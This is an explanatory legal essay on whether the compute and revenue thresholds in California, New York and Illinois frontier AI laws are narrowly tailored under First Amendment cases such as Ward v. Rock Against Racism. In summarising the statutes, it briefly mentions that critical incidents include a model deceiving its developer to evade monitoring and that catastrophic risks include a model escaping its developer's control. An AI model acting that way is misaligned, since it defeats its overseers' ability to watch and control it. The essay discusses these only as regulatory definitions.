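# Narrow tailoring of compute and revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws under Ward v. Rock Against Racism

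## The thresholds in frontier AI laws and the question they raise

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have each enacted one since September 2025, and all three cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Many of these duties require developers to publish information, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts what a government can make people say as well as what it can stop them from saying. A state may therefore have to defend its thresholds in court. May it place duties on every model trained with more than 10^26 operations when some of those models are harmless and some smaller ones are not?

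Courts would likely apply the test from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision about noise from concerts in New York's Central Park. Under *Ward*, a law that burdens speech without regard to its content must be narrowly tailored, meaning that it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary to serve the government's interest.

### Why the laws count operations

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs fit the training data. A computer does this with an enormous quantity of additions and multiplications. One such step, on numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole of training is the model's training compute. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. The laws count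 a total.)

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10^26 operations. One chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do this, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months. SB 53's author said that companies at this level "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" to train the most advanced models, according to a statement reproduced in a bill analysis for the California Legislature.

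Crossing 10^26 operations does not in itself give a model a dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen. Legislators use compute mainly because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, and legislators who want precautions in place before release cannot wait for the results. The California and New York definitions of "frontier developer" therefore include a company that has begun training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, even if the run is far from finished.

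The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lists criteria for a good threshold. In an annual review of the law's definitions, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations does well on predictability and simplicity, and passably on verification, since developers often keep the figure private and others have to estimate it.

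These are administrative advantages, though, and none of them concerns danger. The same clause directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development," which describes how advanced a model is relative to others rather than how dangerous it is. The threshold therefore fits the state's interest only if the danger lies mostly at the frontier. California's legislators adopted that premise in their findings, which refer to serious risks "from the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" and to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. A few lines later, they conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need additional legislation. A challenger will quote that concession, and the state will quote it too, as evidence that the legislature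 knew about the rest of the problem and chose where to begin.

### The lines compared

The 10^26 figure predates all of the state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it in 2023 for a federal reporting duty, and California's SB 1047 used it the following year.

| Law | Compute line | Money line | Status | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | October 2023 |
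| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | More than 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a model already covered | Training cost above $100 million for the 10^26 line | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Never took effect |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Enacted | 1 January 2027 |
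| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Enacted | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act (European Union, 2024) | More than 10^25 | None | In force | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. In Europe, a model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can try to rebut that presumption. A developer above 10^26 in California has no way to contest its model's classification. The federal government has stopped using a number. According to Mondaq, a recent Trump administration order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the threshold.

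SB 1047 applied its cost threshold to the model, whereas SB 53 applies its revenue threshold to the company. An analysis of SB 1047 for the California State Assembly describes a "covered model" as one that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a 10^26 run eventually costs less than $100 million, so the model would no longer be covered, whatever it can do. Falling prices don't affect SB 53's revenue threshold, but they let more developers afford to cross 10^26, and those with little revenue become frontier developers with the lighter duties.

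New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. According to a summary on JD Supra, it also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model or its output, with similar capabilities, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts how the amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, came to track California's law closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how the $500 million revenue test replaced the spending test. The amendments also removed the provision on distilled models. These changes both help and hurt the case that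 the law is narrowly tailored, because the amended law burdens fewer developers but misses a known way for a small model to acquire a large one's abilities.

Some details of the shared definition matter for fit:

- Only a "foundation model" counts, meaning one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialized biology model is outside the state laws at any size, which is the gap that the 10^23 line in Executive Order 14110 addressed.
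- The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. But a California or New York developer must itself use, or intend to use, the 10^26 operations. A company that lightly modifies somebody else's giant model does not become a frontier developer.
- Revenue means the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, from any line of business. A conglomerate that earns nothing from AI can be a large frontier developer. A richly funded laboratory with no sales cannot, unless an affiliate has them.
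- New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state so far as they are doing academic research on AI models.

No agency in these states can change the thresholds by itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope, but under the final text the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the Legislature. New York and Illinois likewise provide for annual reports that may recommend amendments, beginning in 2028 and 2029.

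### What the lines trigger

A company that crosses only the compute threshold has fairly light duties. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. A system card, which many developers already publish at release, meets this requirement if it contains the same information. The company must also report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. These include the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The deadline for the report is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states require the company to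 tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

The heavier duties begin when revenue passes $500 million. A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) that describes how it decides whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights from theft. Its release reports must summarize the risk assessments and their results. About every three months, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

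Illinois also requires an annual independent third-party audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as the step beyond California and New York. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency duties, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit requirements take effect in January 2028 and the rest of the act in January 2027. A table in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* instead gives January 2028 for transparency reports and incident reports.

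The penalty clauses cover fewer developers than the duties do. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but both clauses apply only to large frontier developers. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, on the Illinois General Assembly site, has the same limit. So a company with a 10^27-operation model and $400 million in revenue must produce a transparency report and incident reports, but these clauses set no fine if it doesn't. The revenue threshold therefore matters more than the attention paid to the 10^26-operation threshold would suggest, because a court that weighs the practical burden of these laws will find that most of it falls on developers above the revenue threshold.

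First Amendment law treats an order to publish differently from an order to test a product or keep it off the market, and the statutes contain both kinds. They require developers to publish the framework, the release report and the audit summary. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are also compelled statements, but they go to a government office, and the statutes exempt them from public-records requests.

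The three states require testing only indirectly. None prescribes a particular test, but they require a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework and penalize it if it doesn't. A company that publishes a promise to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons must then run those tests. The framework is therefore partly a publication and partly a regulation of conduct, and a court could uphold one part without the other.

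SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 drew on the group's report. A later analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor," with transparency as its main tool.

New York and Illinois do keep a requirement that resembles a limit on release. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the 2026 amendment, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar clause. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official evaluates the model. But the requirement has the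 form of a license, so a challenger who regards releasing a model as speech would probably contest it first.

### Fit, and the assumptions behind it

The state's interest is in preventing catastrophe. The statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

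A line at 10^26 can fit that interest poorly in two ways. A law is overinclusive when it burdens people or things that do not cause the harm. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre general-purpose chatbot that would not help anyone build a weapon. The company must still write the framework, publish the assessments and, in Illinois, pay for the audit. A law is underinclusive when it leaves out people or things that do cause the harm. Suppose a rival uses better data and methods to train a model on 5 × 10^25 operations, and that model can walk a novice through making a pathogen. The rival has none of these duties. A clause in SB 53 reflects some of this concern by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report critical incidents involving models below the line.

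How much either error matters depends on the level of scrutiny, or how closely a court examines the law. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient level, a law is upheld if it bears a reasonable relation to a legitimate aim, so a round number that roughly tracks the biggest models would almost certainly pass. Strict scrutiny, the test for most content-based laws, requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means. A compute threshold would be hard to defend under that test, because a challenger could argue that a trigger based on tested abilities is less restrictive. Intermediate scrutiny, the *Ward* test, requires a substantial interest and a means that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Evidence about the threshold is most likely to decide the case at this level.

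The level of scrutiny is in dispute. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the lower court applied intermediate scrutiny, the company wants strict scrutiny on appeal, and California is arguing for rational basis review.

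The *Ward* test governs the thresholds only if the duties burden some speech and are content-neutral. If they burden no speech, the First Amendment has no role. Content-neutral duties apply without regard to the subject or message of what anyone says, as a limit on loudspeaker volume does. A state would contest the first condition, at least for the duties that look most like ordinary product regulation. Developers would contest the second, with some force, because a statute that orders a company to write about catastrophic risk has chosen the subject for it. Assuming both conditions are met, the parties are left to argue about whether 10^26 operations and $500 million match the danger closely enough.

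## The legal test in Clark, Albertini and Ward

The test a court would apply to the thresholds developed from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card. On 31 March 1966, David O'Brien and three companions burned their draft registration certificates on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse, before a crowd that included several FBI agents. Congress had made it a crime to knowingly destroy a certificate the previous year. O'Brien said he wanted to win others over to his antiwar beliefs, and he argued that the First Amendment protected him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to one.

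Chief Justice Warren's opinion set four conditions for a law that regulates conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. The government must have the constitutional power to pass it. The law must further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. The restriction on speech must be "no greater than is essential to the furtherance of that interest."

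Read literally, the fourth condition is one that no compute threshold could meet. If a line at 10^26 operations serves the state's interest, a line at 1.1 × 10^26 would probably serve it about as well and might cover slightly fewer developers, and a challenger could then make the same argument against the new line. The Supreme Court didn't have to settle how literally it meant "essential," because it could think of no means more precise than a ban on destroying certificates. It rejected one alternative, an existing regulation that required men to keep their certificates with them at all times. The appeals court had considered that regulation and concluded that the new crime served no valid purpose. Warren replied that the two rules protected overlapping but different interests (a man who burned somebody else's certificate broke only the statute) and that Congress could provide more than one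 route to prosecution.

### How "essential" lost its force

In 1982 the Community for Creative Non-Violence, which campaigned for the homeless, obtained a permit for a winter demonstration in two Washington parks, the Mall and Lafayette Park. The National Park Service let the group put up 60 tents for up to 150 people and keep watch day and night. It did not let anyone sleep in the tents, because its rules allowed camping only in designated campgrounds and neither park had one. The demonstrators argued that sleeping outdoors in winter was part of their message. An appeals court ruled for them 6 to 5. The majority thought the Park Service could protect the grass by limiting the size, length or frequency of demonstrations.

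The demonstrators lost 7–2 at the Supreme Court in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984). Justice White assumed that the sleeping was expressive. He upheld the ban as a restriction on the time, place or manner of speech rather than its content. He also upheld it under *O'Brien*, and described the two standards as hardly different, since it would be odd to treat an incidental limit on speech more harshly than a direct one. In his view, the appeals court's alternatives showed only that its judges disagreed with the Park Service about how much protection the parks needed. He wrote that the *O'Brien* test did not give judges the "competence to judge how much protection of park lands is wise."

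For a state with a compute threshold, this is the most useful sentence in the opinion. A legislature that chooses 10^26 operations over 10^25 is partly deciding how much risk to tolerate, and a court that follows *Clark* would defer to that decision.

White also declined to judge the ban by this one demonstration. Without it, other groups would ask to camp, some with equally good claims, and the Park Service would have trouble choosing among them. He conceded that a ban on tents and all-night vigils might have protected the parks better, but he found it enough that the existing ban was a "valuable, but perhaps imperfect" measure.

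The next case, Albertini, came closer to a request for an exemption. In 1972 a protester entered Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii and destroyed secret documents by pouring animal blood on them. The commander sent him a letter barring him from the base unless he had written permission. Nine years later he returned for the annual open day, to which the base had invited the public by radio. His friends unfurled a banner reading "Carnival of Death" in front of a B-52 bomber and handed out leaflets. He took photographs and did not disrupt anything. A trial judge convicted him of re-entering the base and sentenced him to three months in prison, but an appeals court held that the First Amendment protected his visit.

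In *United States v. Albertini* (1985), the Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court by a vote of six to three. The protester had argued that his exclusion was not essential to security, since the base had guards and cordons, and other bases had admitted people with similar letters. Justice O'Connor granted that it was not essential "in any absolute sense," since the base could have assigned a military police officer to follow him. But she thought it was a mistake to look for conceivable alternatives. An incidental burden satisfies *O'Brien*, she wrote, so long as the rule promotes a substantial interest that "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation," a standard that brought the meaning of "essential" close to "useful." The three dissenters objected to the statute's reach. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Rules Military May Bar Protesters From Public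 Events at Bases*, Justice Stevens argued that Congress had not meant to punish people who enter a base in response to a general invitation.

O'Connor also held that a neutral rule does not give way merely because someone claims that exempting him would do no harm. Courts look at the rule's general effect, and a commander does not have to wait and see whether a barred visitor behaves himself. A developer could fairly respond that the commander had barred Albertini for something he had done, whereas a company above 10^26 operations may have done nothing except buy a lot of computing. But the campers in *Clark* also lost, even though they had damaged nothing.

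### Ward's two requirements

From 1979 to 1986 an antiracist group called Rock Against Racism held a yearly concert at an open-air bandshell in Central Park. The bandshell was close to a lawn that New York City had set aside for quiet recreation and within earshot of apartments. At the 1984 concert the group exceeded the volume limits despite repeated warnings. The city issued two citations and then shut off the power, and the audience became abusive. In 1986 the city adopted a rule requiring every performer at the bandshell to use the city's sound system and a city-hired technician.

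The group sued. A technician who controls the volume also controls the mix, the balance among instruments and voices, which the group regarded as part of the music. The appeals court agreed that the city had gone further than it needed to, since the city could have ordered the group's own technician to stay below a set level, installed a device that limited the volume, or cut the power as a last resort.

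In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), Justice Kennedy wrote for five of the six Supreme Court justices who sided with the city. He asked whether the city's rule was content-neutral, whether it was narrowly tailored to a significant government interest, and whether it left open ample alternative channels of communication. The last question matters little for a disclosure law, which closes no channels. He wrote that narrow tailoring does not require the least restrictive means, but that it does require two things.

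The government must show that it would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule. Kennedy took this requirement word for word from *Albertini*, and the city met it easily because park users and neighbors had complained for years while Rock Against Racism performed without the city's technician. A state defending a compute threshold should also be able to meet it, at least for the frameworks and incident reports, because it only needs to show that it would be somewhat worse at preventing catastrophes if developers kept this information to themselves.

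The rule also must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Kennedy restated this to mean that a government may not regulate speech in a way that makes a substantial portion of the burden do nothing to advance its goals. Here the result depended on the trial record. The trial judge had found that the technician deferred to performers on the mix and conferred with them before turning anything down. He had also found that the performers who used the system that season, in styles from opera to salsa, were happy with it. Kennedy said the group's objection "would have considerable force" if the rule had seriously harmed performers' ability to get the sound they wanted. There was no evidence that it had, so the rule placed almost no burden on harmless music.

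A compute threshold is harder to defend on this point. No trial is needed to show that the statute burdens a developer with a harmless model, because it orders the developer to write and publish documents it might not otherwise have written. The parties would argue about how large that burden is and whether it accomplishes anything.

The city had also considered a fixed decibel limit but rejected it because the same level affects listeners differently depending on air temperature, foliage and the size of the audience. A challenger to a compute or revenue threshold could point out that in Ward, the leading case on fit, the government avoided a numerical limit because it tracked the harm poorly. However, the Supreme Court never suggested that a decibel limit would have been unconstitutional.

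Kennedy then explained that, when a court measures fit, a rule's validity depends on its relation to "the overall problem the government seeks to correct" and not on how far it helps in an individual case. One of the city's aims was to make sure that concerts were loud enough for the audience to hear, since some performers had arrived with poor equipment and disappointed their crowds. Rock Against Racism had never had this problem, but Kennedy called that fact "beside the point" because the court had to consider all the different groups that used the bandshell.

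Justice Marshall objected in dissent that a city allowed to look only at the overall problem could ban handbills because some people drop them on the street. Kennedy answered in a footnote that a handbill ban would suppress "a great quantity of speech" that causes no litter, fraud or congestion. The bandshell rule dealt with the source of the trouble, bad amplification, without banning the concerts, and he called this "the essence of narrow tailoring."

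The two passages are consistent if the court looks at everyone the rule covers. One quiet performer cannot defeat the rule, but if most of the performers it covers are also quiet, then most of the burden does not serve the rule's purpose, and the rule begins to resemble a handbill ban. By the same reasoning, a state can defend a threshold against a challenge based on one sympathetic developer, but evidence about all the developers above the threshold could still count against it. Kennedy did not say what proportion of harmless cases is too many.

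Whether an AI law is narrowly tailored depends largely on how the harm is defined. If the harm is a model's proven ability to help build a weapon, a threshold of 10^26 operations also covers harmless models, much as a ban on handbills to prevent litter covers handbills that nobody drops. The harm could instead be that companies release very powerful models whose abilities no outsider has checked, in which case every new model above the threshold presents that harm until an outsider checks it. This second definition is better for the state, and California's findings about serious risks from the most advanced systems support it. A court might still be wary of it, because a legislature that defines the harm as uncertainty can justify requiring disclosure from almost anyone.

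### Marshall's dissents

Marshall dissented in both park cases. In *Clark* he complained that the government had offered no evidence of "a real, as opposed to a merely speculative, problem." Nobody had shown that sleeping protesters would wear out the grass more than protesters who were allowed to lie in the same tents and pretend to sleep. He also thought the Supreme Court trusted officials too much once it had found a rule content-neutral. Officials have reasons to overregulate even when they don't want to censor, he argued, because the general public has more political power than the few people who want to protest in a park. That argument fits homeless demonstrators better than it fits companies with revenue above $500 million. His demand for evidence is easier to apply to SB 53, since the catastrophes the law describes have not happened and the state is relying on forecasts.

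Marshall's main objection in *Ward* was logical. The majority had forbidden judges to look for less restrictive alternatives and then told them to strike down any rule that burdens substantially more speech than necessary. Marshall said he was "at a loss to understand" how they could do both, because a court can hardly judge how much burden is necessary without comparing the rule to alternatives. He accused the Supreme Court of replacing scrutiny with "mandatory deference," under which a rule that helped the government only slightly would survive however much it burdened speakers. He preferred the approach of *Schneider v. State* (1939), which struck down a ban on handing out leaflets because the city could punish the people who littered. New York likewise had a general noise ordinance, which it had chosen not to enforce.

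Marshall was right that the two instructions are in tension, and the appeals courts soon had to choose between them. Tasso's *Restoring Less-Speech-Restrictive Alternatives After Ward v Rock Against Racism* (1997) found that almost all of them had chosen deference. They usually ended the inquiry once the government showed that a neutral rule advanced a significant interest. In one of his examples, St. Louis County banned soliciting drivers while standing in the road. A community group presented an expert's eight-point plan for doing it safely, but the Eighth Circuit upheld the ban without weighing the plan.

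Another of his examples closely resembles a compute threshold. In *Carew-Reid v. Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (1990), New York's transit authority had banned amplifiers on subway platforms because musicians who used them routinely played above 85 decibels, which interfered with police communications and track crews. A street musician argued that amplifiers can be played quietly, and that the authority could instead prohibit amplified music above 85 decibels and enforce the limit with meters. The trial court agreed with him, but the Second Circuit reversed, holding that *Ward* did not allow courts to compare alternatives. The authority had used amplifiers as a proxy for loudness, roughly as a compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for danger, and the court allowed this even though loudness was easy to measure. Dangerous abilities are much harder to measure, so a state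 would have a stronger case than the transit authority did if courts still reasoned this way.

The federal appeals court in Washington took the stricter view. In *Henderson v. Lujan* (1992), also in Tasso, a man handed out religious leaflets on sidewalks near the Vietnam Veterans Memorial. The Park Service prohibited leaflets there to preserve a tranquil atmosphere, but the sidewalks ran beside busy streets and the memorial was not visible from them. The court required the Park Service to justify the ban at the places where the man stood, and the Park Service failed to do so.

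### McCullen and the painted line

The Supreme Court returned to narrow tailoring 25 years after *Ward*, in *McCullen v. Coakley*. In 2007, Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway, with exceptions for patients, staff, public workers and people passing by. Eleanor McCullen and several others stood outside clinics and tried to speak gently with arriving women about alternatives to abortion. At the Boston clinic, the law kept them off 56 feet of sidewalk. One of them estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before the law and none afterward.

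In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five justices that the challenged law was content-neutral but not narrowly tailored. The other four also found it unconstitutional, but because they thought it was based on content or viewpoint, according to Middle Tennessee State University's summary of their opinions.

Roberts repeated *Ward*'s wording, including the rule that a content-neutral law need not be the least restrictive means. He then listed alternatives at length, which Kennedy had criticized the appeals court for doing. The same Massachusetts statute already made it a crime to obstruct a clinic entrance. The state could copy a federal law against intimidating patients or a New York City ordinance against following and harassing them. It could also let the police disperse crowds that blocked a door, or ask a court for orders against particular troublemakers.

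Massachusetts answered that it had tried other approaches and they had failed, but the record did not support this. The state could not name one prosecution under the existing laws in at least 17 years, and its latest examples of court orders dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, while the buffer zones applied at every clinic in the state. The overall problem therefore counted against the government this time, because the law covered a much larger area than the problem did.

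A Boston police captain had told legislators that a fixed buffer zone would "make our job so much easier." In *McCullen v. Coakley*, Chief Justice Roberts agreed that a "painted line on the sidewalk is easy to enforce," but wrote that efficiency is not the First Amendment's main objective. The government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail to achieve its interests, "not simply that the chosen route is easier."

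Legislators also chose compute thresholds largely because they are easy to apply. After *McCullen*, a state probably could not defend a threshold on that ground alone. It would have to explain why a trigger tied more closely to the danger would not work, for example because test results arrive too late to secure precautions before release.

There is some dispute over whether Roberts tightened the test in *McCullen* or only applied it. On its face, *McCullen* changes nothing. It quotes *Ward* with approval, and it concerns alternatives that burden *substantially* less speech, whereas the appeals court in *Ward* had looked for any alternative that burdened less. The facts also explain much of the difference in outcome. Before New York hired a technician, it had warned Rock Against Racism, cited it, dealt with the aftermath of a power cut and considered two other solutions. Massachusetts had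 hardly used the laws it already had. Its new law also prevented close conversation and leafleting on a public sidewalk, which the Supreme Court considers especially deserving of protection, while New York's use of a technician restricted almost no speech.

Still, it is hard to see how the reasoning in *Carew-Reid* could survive *McCullen*, because a court that refuses to consider a decibel limit cannot find out whether that limit would fail. *McCullen* is also hard to reconcile with *O'Brien*, where an existing rule against much the same conduct did not count against the new one. The most plausible reading is that *McCullen* kept *Ward*'s standard but changed the proof required, so that a government must now present evidence about the obvious alternatives. The majority opinion would have sent a stronger signal if Kennedy, who wrote *Ward*, had joined it, but he joined one of the concurrences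 instead.

The Supreme Court moved back toward deference in two 2025 decisions. In *TikTok v. Garland* it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. In both cases the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, repeated the *Albertini* formula, and did not treat the existence of less restrictive options as a reason to strike down the law. A state would cite these cases, and a developer would cite *McCullen*. All of them, from *O'Brien* on, concern laws that stop people from doing something, so they apply by analogy to a law that orders a company to publish something.

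### Commercial speech and facial challenges

A week after *Ward*, the Court extended a similar standard to commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a sale or, more loosely, promotes a product. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), campus police had arrested a saleswoman for demonstrating housewares in a State University of New York dormitory, because campus rules excluded most private businesses. An earlier case had said that a restriction on commercial speech must not be more extensive than necessary, and the appeals court read this as requiring the least restrictive means. Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, held that the fit between the law's ends and its means must be reasonable and in proportion to the interest, but need not be perfect. The government must prove that fit. He saw no sense in protecting sales talk more strictly than the political speech in *Clark*. A developer's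 release report describes a product and its intended uses, so a court could treat it as commercial speech. If it then applied the *Fox* standard, the argument about the threshold would be much the same as under *Ward*.

The form of the lawsuit also affects the result. In an as-applied challenge, a party argues that a law is unconstitutional in the party's own circumstances and asks the court to block enforcement there. In a facial challenge, the party asks the court to strike the law down for everybody. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made facial challenges harder. Trade associations had sued to block Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts and required them to explain some of those decisions to users. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered mainly the best-known applications, such as Facebook's news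 feed. In a facial challenge, a court must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which applications are unconstitutional, and strike the law down only if those are substantial in number compared with the legitimate ones. A developer that challenged all of SB 53 would have to go through each duty for each kind of covered company, including duties such as incident reporting that a court might well find legitimate, so it would do better to challenge one duty at a time.

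### A harmless model asks for an exemption

Suppose the company from the earlier example, which has $600 million in revenue and a mediocre chatbot trained on 2 × 10^26 operations, asks a federal court to exempt it from SB 53's heavier duties. Its model passes every available safety test, and the court assumes that those duties burden speech and are content-neutral.

Nobody will dispute that preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest, so California argues that it would protect that interest less effectively without the duties. The company replies that removing them would change nothing for its own model. This reply is weak under *Clark* and *Albertini*, because the court will consider the duties' effect on all large frontier developers. The company is like the barred visitor who promised to behave. If the court exempted it, other developers would seek exemptions based on equally good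 test results, and the state would have to decide whose results to believe.

California can also give an answer that the government did not need in the park cases. Outsiders know that a model is harmless only because someone tested it, and SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its testing and publish a summary of the results. If a passing score exempted the company from that requirement, the state would have to trust the reported score or check it independently. Tests also miss some dangerous capabilities. A model that gives no help with a pathogen during testing might give some later, after a user fine-tunes it or finds a better way to ask.

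The company has a stronger argument that the law's burden is wasted, but it cannot win on this point with evidence about one model. Suppose the law covers 20 models. If two of them are harmless, most of the burden falls where the state intended, and the company is an unlucky exception. If 18 are harmless, the company can invoke the handbill footnote. California would respond that a published report of clean results is useful too, since the state wants to know which models are dangerous and which are not. That response is persuasive for the report at release, but less so for duties that continue after the model has passed, such as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A court could treat these duties separately.

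Under *McCullen*, the company would then propose an alternative, perhaps an exemption for any model that passes agreed tests, or a full capability trigger in place of the compute threshold. California could not reject the proposal just because counting operations is simpler. It would have to show that the alternative would fail or would not spare much speech. The second argument looks stronger, because a company would have to run the tests, document them and hand over the results to earn its exemption, and SB 53 already requires much of that. This argument is weaker if the company offers to file its results confidentially, because it would then avoid most of the compelled publication while the state would still get the information.

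On these facts the company would probably lose. Its chances would improve if it stopped asking for an exception for itself and defined a class of models that don't pose the danger, using a feature officials can check without relying on the developer. The leafleter in *Henderson* won because anyone could see that the memorial was out of view from where he stood. Clean test results are harder for a judge to check, and the developer usually produces them.

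## When a law leaves out part of the problem

The company with the harmless chatbot would argue that SB 53 covers too many models. It might also argue that the law covers too few, since a rival can train a more dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations and not be covered. The second argument is an odd one to make under the First Amendment, because the law burdens less speech by leaving the rival out, and covering the rival would not reduce the company's own obligations.

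Courts consider the objection that a speech law restricts too little because a gap in the law can be evidence of why the government restricted the rest. Suppose a city banned every lawn sign except those praising the mayor. The ban would restrict slightly less speech than a ban on all signs, but it would be much worse, because the exception would show that the city objected to criticism rather than clutter. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court conceded that the idea of a speech law restricting too little is "surprising at first glance," but explained that a government can use exemptions to favor one side of a debate or to choose which subjects people may discuss.

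A gap can also suggest that a law accomplishes very little, even if legislators meant well. If a state restricts one source of a harm and ignores others that are just as bad, it burdens some speakers and makes hardly anyone safer. A compute threshold is more vulnerable to this argument than to the argument that the state is suppressing an opinion, since it is hard to see what opinion California could suppress by counting computing operations.

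### A judicial candidate's fundraising letter

The best precedent for a state whose law leaves out part of the problem is *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida's code of judicial conduct prohibited candidates for elected judgeships from personally asking for campaign money, but allowed them to set up committees to ask for it. In 2009 Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for a county court, sent a mass mailing asking for contributions and posted the letter on her website, as SCOTUSblog recounts. The Florida Bar disciplined her, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the sanction.

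The US Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts, who had written *McCullen* the year before, accepted that the rule restricted speech because of its content and applied strict scrutiny. Justice Ginsburg, one of the five, did not join the part of his opinion on the level of scrutiny. Roberts held that Florida had a compelling interest in public confidence in its judges. Williams-Yulee did not dispute that interest but argued that the rule served it badly, because a candidate's committee could ask the same people for the same money, and the candidate could then send them thank-you notes. A donor who hoped for favorable treatment in court could easily make sure the candidate knew about the gift.

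Roberts replied that a "state need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop," as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*. Florida could start with the part that worried it most. A request from the person who may one day decide your case is harder to refuse than one from a committee, and it looks worse to the public. He also declined to penalize Florida for leaving candidates more ways to raise money when nothing suggested that its stated reason was a pretext.

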